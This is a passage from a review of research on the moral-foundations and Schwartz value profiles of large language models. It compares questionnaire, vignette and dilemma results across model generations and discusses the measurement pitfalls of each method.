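| GPT-4.1 nano | C, MFQ-30 | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | C, MFQ-30 | 4.35 | 4.97 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | C, MFQ-30 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 1.82 | 2.33 | 0.83 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | C, MFQ-30 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 2.0 |
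| DeepSeek V3.1 | C, MFQ-30 | 4.50 | 4.82 | 2.92 | 2.48 | 1.35 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | C, MFQ-30 | 4.02 | 4.88 | 2.17 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | C, MFQ-30 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | C, MFQ-30 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 1.7 |

The studies differ in their instructions as well as their questionnaires. Aksoy told the models not to apologize or use words such as "cannot", "however" and "unfortunately", which may have led them to rate items they would otherwise have declined to answer.

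Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models with published results in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, which shows its scores only in charts. In April 2026, they gave the MFQ-30 and six other questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and both Claude 4.5 models from the table. The models generally scored higher on fairness and care than on the binding foundations. Of the 20 traits the seven questionnaires measure, fairness and care were among the six furthest above their scale midpoints, and purity was among the six furthest below.

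This study also casts doubt on the strangest row in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose care score is no higher than its loyalty score. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most similar profiles of any pair, but in the table their care scores differ by 1.5 points. Costa and colleagues give Sonnet's fairness score as 3.00 with a standard error of 1.00, which is exactly what two usable answers of 2 and 4 would produce. Its purity score of 2.50, with a standard error of 0.50, would fit answers of 2 and 3. Costa and colleagues mention that models sometimes refused to give a valid rating but don't discuss this row. It probably rests on very few answers, so the comparisons below leave it out.

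*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the best design so far for comparing generations. The researchers gave the MFQ-2 to 20 models under one protocol, asking every item 20 times. The sample includes GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, three successive Claude models from 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, and pairs of Gemini, Llama, Qwen and Kimi models. But they were asking whether Chinese and American models differ, so they averaged the foundation scores by country. The models as a group rated care highest, and the two countries' models did not detectably differ in this. These averages can't show whether GPT-4.1 differs from GPT-4.

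No MFQ-30 or MFQ-2 scores were found for the GPT-6, Claude 5, Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 generations, though some may exist. No study was found that follows a whole model line, from first release to latest, with one protocol. Any longer trend therefore has to be pieced together from separate studies.

### Rank, level and lead

The ranking is the best-supported of the three findings. In all 14 usable MFQ-30 profiles from protocol C, care and fairness both score above all three binding foundations. The models come from six companies and range from the tiny GPT-4.1 nano to Grok 4. Kirgis found a related pattern using vignettes: models on average rated violations of care and fairness more harshly than people did. It is less clear whether care or fairness ranks first. Fairness scores higher in 11 of the 14 profiles, but often by only one or two tenths of a point, and care scores higher for GPT-4o and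 GPT-4o mini.

To see whether the scores and the lead are steady, one has to compare a model with its successor. Protocol C allows this three times, if GPT-4.1 mini counts as the successor to GPT-4o mini:

| Step | Average of care and fairness | Lead over the binding foundations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | 4.35 to 4.40 | 2.2 to 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 mini | 4.87 to 4.61 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
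| DeepSeek V3 to V3.1 | 4.65 to 4.66 | 1.7 to 2.4 |

The average of care and fairness barely changed in two of these steps and fell by a quarter of a point in the third. That drop means little, because reversing the answer scale moved Gemma 4's care score by about 0.6 points per item. The lead of care and fairness over the binding foundations, however, grew by 0.7 to 0.9 points in each step, almost entirely because the binding scores fell.

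Three steps from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and model size matters more than generation here. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano together, yet their leads are 3.1 and 0.5. The DeepSeek line may not have continued in the same direction, since Shao and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3.2 as relatively high on authority and purity. However, they used different instructions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer on 38% of all items, the highest rate of any model they tested.

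Aksoy's data include an earlier step, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, in which scores barely changed. Care went from 4.70 to 4.64, and no foundation changed by more than 0.23 points on the five-point scale. The gap between care and the average binding score stayed at about 1.1 points. If the lead has grown in the GPT line, the growth does not appear to have begun with this step.

Missing answers also make the lead of care and fairness harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues let models reply "N/A" when a question made no sense for an AI, and retried an item up to four times before recording it as unanswered. Even so, 27% of loyalty items and 22% of purity items had no rating. They calculated each foundation's score from the remaining items. If a new version declines to rate the item about pride in its country's history, and its predecessor gave that item a 1, its loyalty score will rise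 even if its other ratings stay the same.

### Scores at the top of the scale

GPT-4o mini scores 5 on care, the maximum on the MFQ-30, so any successor could only match it or score lower. Because of this ceiling effect, the drop to 4.50 in GPT-4.1 mini is weak evidence of a declining concern for suffering. The Norwegian respondents in the study by Andersen and Dichas averaged the equivalent of about 3.5 on both care and fairness on this scale, so their scores could rise as well as fall.

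The standard errors show that the other models are closer to the ceiling than their averages suggest. Costa and colleagues attribute those errors to variation between repeated runs, but their size fits differences between the six items of each foundation much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave almost identical ratings whenever they repeated a question in the persona tests, yet its care score has a standard error of 0.50.

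Suppose that a model gives five of the six items a 5 and falls short on the remaining one by *d* points. Then:

average = 5 − *d*/6

standard error = *d*/6

A model's score and its standard error add up to exactly 5 when at least five of the six items are at the maximum of 5, and only then. DeepSeek V3.1's care score is 4.50 with an error of 0.50, so five items must be at 5 and the sixth at 2. The sum is also 5, to two decimals, for the care scores of DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for the fairness scores of DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. In each case, a single item accounts for the whole difference between the score and 5. The paper doesn't identify the item, but the care scale includes the statement that killing a human being can never be right, and the fairness scale includes a statement against unequal inheritance. A model could reject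 either statement without caring less about cruelty or unfair treatment.

If so, a future rise in one of these care scores from 4.5 to 5 would mean only that the model had changed its answer to one question, and the scale could not measure a stronger concern for suffering.

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, found a similar crowding of answers in older models. They had seven models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and three versions of Claude 3, answer the MFQ-30 as 200 randomly assembled people of different ages, religions and countries. To measure how much the answers bunched together, they used an index based on entropy *H*, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the six options:

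inertia = 1 − *H* / log₂ 6

The score is 0 if a model uses all six options equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. Fairness scored 0.50 and care 0.46, while the binding foundations scored between 0.17 and 0.20. About 90% of the fairness and care ratings fell on two neighbouring options, even though the personas ranged from farm workers to senior administrators. More than 90% of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do.

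Such bunching may go back to GPT-3. Changing the example in the prompt at least occasionally changed DaVinci2's answer to each of the first ten questions, but DaVinci3 always gave the same answer to five of them. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that models trained with reinforcement learning answer so confidently that the questionnaire becomes less sensitive.

Forced choices avoid the ceiling, because a model can't give two competing options the top rating. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, used GPT-4o to write 3,302 stories that each present five increasingly serious dilemmas. One story begins with a found wallet and a person who can't pay the rent. A stranger then claims the wallet and later draws a knife. At each step the model chooses between two actions. Three language models labelled each action with the moral foundation it served, and people settled the cases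 where all three disagreed. A foundation's preference score is the share of times a model chose it when it was available, shifted so that 0 means half the time.

For most of the nine models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the order of preference was care, fairness, purity, authority, liberty, loyalty. Care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 at every step in every model. The paper concludes that the preference for care decreased as the dilemmas became more serious, which is hard to reconcile with its description of care as exceptionally stable. Fairness scores rose in some models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, where they went from +0.03 to +0.18 over the five steps.

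When a dilemma set care against fairness, models chose care 52% of the time, close to a tie. They chose care over loyalty 81% of the time. They also chose purity over fairness 57% of the time, even though fairness has the higher overall score for most models. This can happen because the overall score also depends on which other foundations each one was paired with, and how often. The results for care, purity and fairness fit a simple order, with care first, purity second and fairness third, although Wu and colleagues treat them as a sign of circular preferences. The evidence that fairness ranks in the top two is therefore weaker for dilemmas than for questionnaires.

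The study found stability within a story, and its nine models come from one period. It also matters that GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas and was one of the models tested, and that 38% of all actions were labeled care, compared with 3% for purity.

### Equality or proportionality?

GPT-4o mini is the only model in the table with scores on both questionnaires. On the MFQ-30 it scored 4.73 for fairness, or 95% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. The MFQ-2 splits fairness into proportionality and equality, on which the model scored 75% and 40% of the way up the scale. The MFQ-2 figures are averages over four languages, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from translation alone. The model's answers show strong agreement with fair treatment in general, moderate agreement with reward by merit, and weaker agreement with equal incomes and resources.

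In all four models that Aksoy tested, care scored highest of the six foundations, proportionality came second, and equality came last, below even purity. Equality also came last when Aksoy averaged the results for Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, equality fell from 2.66 to 2.59 and proportionality from 4.23 to 4.00, but both drops were smaller than the spread of scores for either model. So on the MFQ-2, models put "care and fairness" first only if fairness means proportionality.

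*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) offers some support from another set of models. Before the researchers fine-tuned them to misbehave, the models' average MFQ-2 scores were −0.43 for care, −0.33 for proportionality and +0.09 for equality, on a scale between opposite poles. Proportionality therefore scored close to care, while equality fell on the other side of zero.

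When Haslett and colleagues removed the equality items from their comparison, the models' answers became less similar to those of both Chinese and American respondents. These items were therefore a point of agreement between models and people, so a low equality score doesn't make a model unusual.

A model with a low score may still consider equality when it has to divide something. *EconEvals* (2025) tested this kind of decision with a task that sets equality against efficiency. It reports a strong preference for equality in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and a weaker one in GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. This difference between generations of one model line concerns a part of fairness that the MFQ-30 covers with a single item, so a researcher who gave these four models only the MFQ-30 could easily have missed it.

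## Have loyalty, authority and purity lost weight in newer models?

Loyalty, authority and purity have lost weight in some model lines, but not always together. The main evidence for a general decline comes from Kirgis, who concluded that larger and more capable models differ more from Americans in their moral judgments and show less concern for loyalty and authority. His data are good evidence of how models differ from people, but weaker evidence of change over time.

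### Models and American raters

Kirgis tested six models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, four versions of GPT-4 and o3-mini), four each from Anthropic and Google, three from Meta, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. He compared the 0-to-4 ratings these 21 models gave the vignettes with those of 416 Americans surveyed for a 2015 study.

For every vignette, he subtracted the average human rating from the model's rating. He then averaged these differences over all the vignettes for a foundation:

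difference score = average of (model's rating − average human rating)

People gave an average of 2.0 to the employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. A model that rated him 1.4 would differ from them by −0.6. If the average difference across the loyalty vignettes is negative, the model judges disloyalty more leniently than people do.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. But models and people ranked the foundations' violations in roughly the same order of severity. People also considered the loyalty violations fairly minor. In the first test of the vignettes, people rated these the least wrong, with an average of 2.0, compared with 2.8 for purity.

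The vignettes about social conventions suggest one reason for differences between developers. Most models rated the harmless but odd behavior in them at about 0, while Grok and Llama models rated it at least as harshly as people did. If Grok and Llama models are slightly harsh about everything, that alone would make their loyalty ratings look more human.

Kirgis also had the models justify each rating in one sentence and measured the moral vocabulary they used. For each foundation, he took sets of virtue and vice words, such as words for loyalty and betrayal, and represented each word as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. He then subtracted the average for the vice words from the average for the virtue words, which gave him a scale on which to place every word of a justification. The developers' models differed in their justifications as well as their ratings, with xAI's using less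 language of care and fairness than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Which foundations vary together?

A model that is lenient about disloyalty might also be lenient about disobedience and disgusting acts. To check, Kirgis ranked the models by their average rating for each foundation, then correlated the rankings for each pair of foundations.

The strongest correlations were among loyalty, authority and purity, as the theory predicts for these binding foundations. Loyalty and fairness were only weakly related. Contrary to the theory, care and fairness were not strongly related either, while care correlated strongly with authority and purity. Kirgis suspects that every developer tries to prevent toxic output, whatever other values its models have.

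He then used principal component analysis to draw a map of the models. The method condenses a large table of ratings into a few dimensions:

1. Subtract the average rating of each vignette, which leaves how much harsher or more lenient each model is than average.
2. Find the weighted combination of vignettes on which the models differ most. This becomes the horizontal axis.
3. Find the combination that captures most of the remaining differences and is unrelated to the first. This becomes the vertical axis.
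4. Plot each model by its position on both axes, so that models with similar ratings tend to be close together.

Loyalty has the largest weight on the horizontal axis, so it is the foundation on which the models disagree most. The vertical axis mainly separates models that are stricter about purity from models that are stricter about fairness and liberty. Purity is therefore partly independent of loyalty, even though the two are correlated across models.

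Models from the same developer tended to cluster, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a group to the left of all the others. Most models were far from the human average, especially the newer and more capable ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to it, and so were every developer's smaller and earlier models.

### Do newer models move away from people?

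Kirgis calls the growing distance between models and people perhaps his most significant finding. He says newer models value foundations like loyalty and authority less, and care, fairness and liberty more. He doesn't mention purity here. He makes the claim about every developer in his introduction but about "almost all" of them in his results section, and he leaves it out of the abstract on his website.

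Release date alone doesn't explain the exceptions. DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Scout came out in 2025, later than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet models from DeepSeek, xAI and Meta are closer to the human average. Some difference between the companies, such as their training data or post-training, must matter too.

A company's newer models are usually also larger and more capable. GPT-4.5 differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in all three ways, so a difference between their results could come from any of them. The sample includes pairs that could help separate these factors, such as Claude 3 Opus, the flagship of an older generation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from a newer one. But the paper reports no scores for individual models and doesn't estimate a trend by release date. The claim is based on the positions of points on the map, and according to the appendix, that analysis used 16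 sets of responses, five fewer than the number of models.

The human baseline is also narrow. Kirgis calls the sample nationally representative, but the vignettes' developers recruited only people aged 18 to 40 from an online panel, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Older Americans might view disrespect for a parent or a judge differently. Kirgis recommends combining several human samples and warns that his results are preliminary.

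The flaw in his scoring formula, which can make the ratings from xAI's models and most of OpenAI's slightly too low, probably matters less. It might exaggerate how lenient OpenAI's models are about disloyalty, but it should affect care and fairness too, and the ratings from xAI's models were still close to people's.

*LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) seems to contradict the finding about Meta. It grades five models from 0 to 100 on each foundation, and all five are below the human baseline on loyalty, authority and purity. Llama 3.1 70B is the furthest below, with 74.6 on loyalty against 88.4 for people, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly level at 87.5. However, the grades measure performance, and Llama also has the lowest grades for care and fairness, so a low grade for loyalty doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives loyalty little weight.

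### Is it honesty?

Kirgis suggests that the loyalty vignettes mostly set loyalty against honesty, which developers reward in post-training. In Kirgis's seminar slides, for example, a mayor says that the neighbouring town is much better. If the mayor believes this, it would be more loyal to keep quiet or pretend otherwise, but a model trained to value honesty may rate the remark as hardly wrong.

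The employee who jokes about his company's bad year fits less well. The joke may be accurate, but he could have kept it to himself without deceiving anyone. People presumably object to him mocking his employer in front of its rivals.

Only half of the sixteen loyalty vignettes involve someone stating or joking about an opinion. The others include a coach celebrating with the opposing players who have just won and a man leaving the family business for its main competitor. If honesty is the explanation, models should be more lenient than people mainly about the vignettes involving opinions. Kirgis's ratings could test this, but he reports only averages for the whole foundation.

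The absence of overt harm could also explain leniency on the loyalty items. The vignettes' developers deliberately kept such harm out of these items, so a model that judges acts mainly by the harm they cause would be lenient about all sixteen, whether or not anyone is being honest. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) contains scenarios in which loyalty conflicts more sharply with honesty, including one where a person discovers that a close friend at the same organization has made a serious error that nobody else noticed.

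Whatever the cause, leniency about these acts doesn't show that a model treats loyalty as unimportant, because nearly all of them involve siding with a rival or criticizing one's own group. A model could excuse every one and still rate abandoning a friend in danger as very wrong.

### Loyalty, authority and purity in successive versions

The MFQ-30 asks about the importance of loyalty more directly, and the scores published by Costa and colleagues allow comparisons that Kirgis's averages do not. Split by foundation, the binding scores of their three pairs of successive versions changed as follows:

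| Step | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | 2.26 to 1.42 | 2.35 to 1.60 | 1.83 to 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 mini | 2.98 to 2.57 | 3.18 to 2.32 | 3.32 to 1.37 |
| DeepSeek V3 to V3.1 | 2.95 to 2.92 | 3.20 to 2.48 | 2.55 to 1.35 |

All nine scores fell. Authority fell by 0.7 to 0.9 points each time. Purity fell the most in each step, though only by a very small margin in the first, and it dropped by nearly two points between the mini models. Loyalty had the least consistent decline and hardly changed in the DeepSeek models, although it showed the widest gap between models and people in Kirgis's study.

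Reversing the answer scale moved Gemma 4's care score by 0.6 points. Two of the three falls in purity are far larger than that, while the third and the falls in authority are only slightly larger. Two of the three falls in loyalty are smaller. The fall in the GPT line may be fairly recent, since the binding scores in Aksoy's study barely changed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

A model's score can fall without moving it further from people. The Norwegians surveyed by Andersen and Dichas averaged the equivalent of about 2.3 on purity. GPT-4o mini scored one point above them and GPT-4.1 mini one point below, so the two models are equally far from the Norwegian average. DeepSeek went from slightly above that average to a full point below it. GPT-4o was already below it, and GPT-4.1 is further below. The two Qwen3 models in the Norwegian study are also recent, but they do not score low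 on purity.

These data also offer a test of the claim about size. Costa and colleagues include several small and large models from the same generation:

| Generation | Average of loyalty, authority and purity, smallest model first |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | mini 3.2, full 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | nano 3.4, mini 2.1, full 1.3 |
| Llama 4 | Scout 2.9, Maverick 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | Fast 2.0, full 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lite 1.7, full 2.6 |

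Larger GPT and Llama models score lower on the binding foundations than smaller ones, as Kirgis's claim would predict. The larger Gemini model scores much higher than the smaller one, and the Grok models barely differ. Comparing a small older model with a large newer one could therefore exaggerate a decline at OpenAI and hide one at Google.

Scores also depend on the language of the questionnaire. Shao and colleagues gave the MFQ-30 to each model in both Chinese and English. Loyalty, authority and purity tended to score higher in Chinese, and fairness lower. An apparent decline in those three foundations could therefore come from the language if older models were tested in Chinese and newer ones in English.

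### Models of 2026

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same vignettes but asks for choices instead of ratings. It tested GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, all with reasoning turned off. Each prompt described two violations and asked which was morally worse. The violations fell into seven categories, which make 21 possible pairs: loyalty, authority, purity, fairness, liberty, and care split into physical and emotional harm. The study used six sets of pairs, from the most to the least severe violations, and presented every pair in both orders.

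A forced choice removes the effect of any general tendency to pick low numbers. The researchers used the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" to calculate how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other, then averaged the results over all six sets and both orders. The averages formed a consistent ranking for four of the five models. Llama 4 Maverick's were circular, as when A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A.

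| Model | Violations from worst to least bad, all choices pooled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | physical harm, purity, liberty, fairness, emotional harm, authority, loyalty |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | physical harm, liberty, purity, fairness, emotional harm, authority, loyalty |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | physical harm, liberty, purity, fairness, authority, emotional harm, loyalty |

Loyalty is last in all four rankings and authority is close to last, but purity is second or third, ahead of fairness. So purity hasn't lost weight on every measure, at least if condemning the acts in these vignettes counts as valuing purity. Purity scores may be low on the MFQ-30 because only that questionnaire has items about chastity and God's approval. A model could reject those items and still strongly condemn the disgusting acts in the vignettes, some of which, such as urinating in a public pool, could also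 harm others.

Like the models, most people in an earlier study with the same design ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. The violations were also imperfectly matched in severity, since human raters had judged the physical harm more severe than the disloyalty in every set. Wasson and colleagues therefore caution that the rankings may partly reflect how serious the particular acts were.

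The rankings also varied a lot between tests, which the pooled results hide. Each model faced six sets in two orders, for 60 tests in total, and only 36 of them produced a consistent ranking. Authority and loyalty took the bottom two places in 20 of those 36, while purity ranked anywhere from first to last. In one set, when the order of the options was reversed, purity fell from second place to last in Grok's ranking and loyalty rose from last to third. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its ranking stayed the same after the reversal in only three of the six sets.

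*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to show the opposite result for authority and purity. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared pairs of people who had each done one thing and chose the morally better person. The 229 acts included good and bad deeds. Each act started with a rating of 1000 under Elo, the system used to rank chess players, and gained points when the person who had done it won a comparison.

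Acts related to authority had the highest average rating in eight models, and acts related to loyalty in the other two. Purity acts came last in all ten. The averages across models were 1019 for authority and 972 for purity. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 47 points means the higher-rated person wins about 57% of the time.

These ratings measure how good the models judge people to be, not how much weight they give a foundation. A model that gave purity a lot of weight would give low ratings to people who violate it and to their acts. The averages also depend on how many good and bad deeds each foundation includes. Purity's last place in Zhang and colleagues' study is therefore compatible with its high place in the pooled choices of Wasson and colleagues, where a high place means that models judged violations harshly. Neither study tested an older version alongside its successor, so neither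 can show whether the weight of the binding foundations has changed.

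## Which Schwartz values do models rank highest, and has the order changed?

Since 2023, chatbots have usually ranked universalism and benevolence near the top of Schwartz's ten values and power at or near the bottom, much as most human populations do. The positions of self-direction, security, conformity and tradition vary with the model and, even more, with how researchers ask the question. Only a few studies tested two versions of one model line with the same protocol, so most comparisons over time are between separate studies.

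### The earliest profiles

The six English-language models that Pellert and colleagues tested predate the chatbots and did not rank the values in a common order. DistilRoBERTa scored fairly low on everything except hedonism, stimulation and, to some extent, benevolence. DeBERTa scored high on achievement, and noticeably higher when the portraits described men. BART and a multilingual version of DeBERTa barely distinguished between the ten values. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, these models emphasized loyalty, authority and purity more than politically moderate Americans did, unlike most later chatbots. They are a poor baseline for a trend because they classified answer options instead of giving ratings.

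In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues collected value profiles from Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the models' centred scores with the median of 49 cultural groups totalling 53,472 people. All four models scored above the human median on universalism and below it on achievement, power and face. Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 also scored higher on self-direction and lower on security, but GPT-3.5 did not score higher on self-direction or lower on societal security. Some models scored above the human median on benevolence and conformity, and others scored below it.

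These results show how each model compares with people, not how it ranks its own values. If the human median for security is a centred score of +0.4 and a model scores +0.2, the model is below the median but still rates security above its own average. The paper also presents the differences as *t* values, which depend on how much a model's ten runs varied, so a model that answers almost identically each time can get a large *t* value for a tiny difference.

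In each of ten trials, all four models chose universalism over power in one dilemma about mental health care and self-direction over tradition in another. These choices give a limited view of the models' own priorities.

### Early 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 and others

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the PVQ-40 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1 with the standard instruction to say how much each portrait is "like you". The analysis combines the ten values into Schwartz's four higher-order groups, so it can't show whether universalism or benevolence came first. It estimates a coefficient β for each group, using openness to change as the reference:

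odds of a higher rating, relative to openness items = *e*^β

For self-transcendence items β was 1.27, so the odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as large as for openness items (pleasure, novelty and independence). Conservation items were rated about the same as openness items. For self-enhancement items (power and achievement) β was −0.49, with an interval from −1.13 to +0.12, so GPT-4o and Gemini did not clearly rate them below openness items. DeepSeek-R1 did, with an additional effect of −2.08, but the interval runs from −5.28 to −0.10, so the extra drop could be anywhere from slight to very large.

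Segerer sees a match with collectivist Chinese culture. DeepSeek's written explanations suggest a simpler reading, which Segerer also considers. DeepSeek denied having personal goals or any desire to impress others, while Gemini treated good performance as a form of success and chose "a little like me". The two models may differ less in how they value success than in whether they treat a question about personal ambition as applying to an AI.

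Jordan Loewen-Colón and colleagues used the Core Values Finder, a questionnaire covering nineteen values, to test nine models as they stood in February 2025. In the Smith School of Business interview *The Culture Clash with AI Bots*, Loewen-Colón says universal care was the most common priority and most models scored low on the desire for power. Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek leaned towards following rules, which is closest to Schwartz's conformity, while Grok and Llama leaned towards self-direction. The interview gives no scores, and Loewen-Colón warns that the same prompt can produce quite different answers.

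### Value Portrait: replies to real questions

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, did not ask models to describe themselves. They had 44 models rate replies to questions that people really ask, and they used human answers to decide which value each reply measured:

1. They collected 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each.
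2. They recruited 681 people, about 46 for each reply, who rated how similar the reply was to their own thoughts. The same people filled in the PVQ-21, a short version of the portrait questionnaire.
3. They counted a reply towards a value if people with high scores on that value tended to find the reply similar to their own thoughts, with a correlation of at least 0.3.
4. They had each model rate the same replies under six prompts, three of which reversed the order of the answer options, and centred the results.

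Step 3 exists because readers are bad at guessing which values a text expresses. Han and colleagues checked two older datasets in which people or models had read the texts and labeled their values. Only 5% of the sampled texts in one dataset and 10% in the other appealed to people who held the labeled value.

Most of the 44 models ranked benevolence, security and self-direction highest, and power, achievement and tradition lowest. Universalism, which scored high in the questionnaire studies, was roughly neutral. This may be partly because the questions mostly concern personal development, relationships and everyday ethics, where world peace and the protection of nature seldom come up.

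Some replies probably count towards a value by accident. With 46 raters, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.3 in about 4% of the 5,200 pairs of a reply and a value, or roughly 220 pairs, and Han and colleagues found 549. Accidental matches pull a value's score towards neutral, so they can't explain why security ranks high, but they could hide a moderate preference for universalism.

Han and colleagues also found that scores varied more between values in larger models than in smaller models of the same line, which scored nearly the same on every value. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, scored higher on benevolence than its other models.

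### Models of 2025 and 2026 in value conflicts

The most detailed scores for recent models come from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. (A different Zhang team compared good and bad deeds.) They gave ten models the PVQ-40 and a set of stories in which two opposing values conflict. In one, a country plans a dam that would give it control over a region but cause severe droughts downstream. In another, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse. They wrote three stories for each of twelve pairs of values and had GPT-4o turn each story into five versions. After every story, they asked the model what the people involved should do and why. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 6, how much the answer's writer resembled someone guided by each of the two values.

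The table below compares these results with the earlier ones. The numbers are centred scores, recalculated here from the paper's figures so that each model's ten values add up to zero. Studies listed without numbers published only a description or a comparison with people. The table omits the largest sample so far, the 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), because its Schwartz scores were converted from a different survey.

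| Year | Model | Study | Highest | Lowest (last = lowest, where scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bard, Claude 2, GPT-4 | Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | above people: universalism, self-direction | below people: achievement, power, security |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | above people: universalism | below people: achievement, power, face |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 | Segerer | self-transcendence values | no clear lowest group |
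| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Segerer | self-transcendence values | self-enhancement values |
| 2025 | Nine models | Smith School of Business | universal care | power |
| 2025 | Most of 44 models | Han and colleagues | benevolence, security, self-direction | tradition, power, achievement |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Zhang and colleagues | security 1.59, universalism 1.39, benevolence 1.36 | stimulation −1.53, hedonism −2.01, power −2.18 |
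| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zhang and colleagues | security 1.69, benevolence 1.59, universalism 1.46 | stimulation −1.41, hedonism −2.04, power −2.24 |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | benevolence 1.86, universalism 1.43, security 1.16 | achievement −1.17, hedonism −1.80, power −2.07 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Zhang and colleagues | benevolence 1.54, universalism 1.47, security 1.30 | achievement −1.16, hedonism −1.80, power −1.86 |
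| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Zhang and colleagues | benevolence 1.59, universalism 1.56, security 1.42 | achievement −1.28, hedonism −1.94, power −1.98 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zhang and colleagues | benevolence 1.80, universalism 1.53, security 1.33 | achievement −1.17, hedonism −1.87, power −2.17 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-Max | Zhang and colleagues | benevolence 1.74, universalism 1.67, self-direction 1.17 | achievement −1.34, hedonism −1.67, power −2.31 |
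| 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Zhang and colleagues | benevolence 1.67, security 1.40, universalism 1.27 | achievement −0.88, hedonism −1.91, power −2.11 |
| 2026 | Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Zhang and colleagues | security and benevolence 1.61, universalism 1.41 | achievement −1.19, hedonism −1.79, power −2.19 |
| 2026 | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Zhang and colleagues | security 1.51, benevolence 1.47, universalism 1.34 | stimulation −1.16, hedonism −1.73, power −2.23 |

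In the 2026 scores, universalism and benevolence are among the top three for all ten models, and power is last for all ten. The order of neighbouring values is less certain. For two models, the paper also prints a separate ranking obtained without any special instructions. In those rankings, hedonism replaces power in last place for GPT-5.2, and universalism overtakes benevolence for Qwen3-Max.

The stories also make some of this order likely. Power competes only with universalism and benevolence, and choosing it often severely harms others. A model could attach some importance to power and still advise against a dam that creates a refugee crisis. Universalism and benevolence never compete with each other, so their relative order depends on how GPT-4o scored answers to different stories.

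The models differ most on conformity. Its centred score is about 0.95 for both GPT models, 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below zero for Qwen3-Max. Tradition ranges from about 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max to 0.7 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. Self-direction ranks third to fifth in every model.

### The same models on the questionnaire

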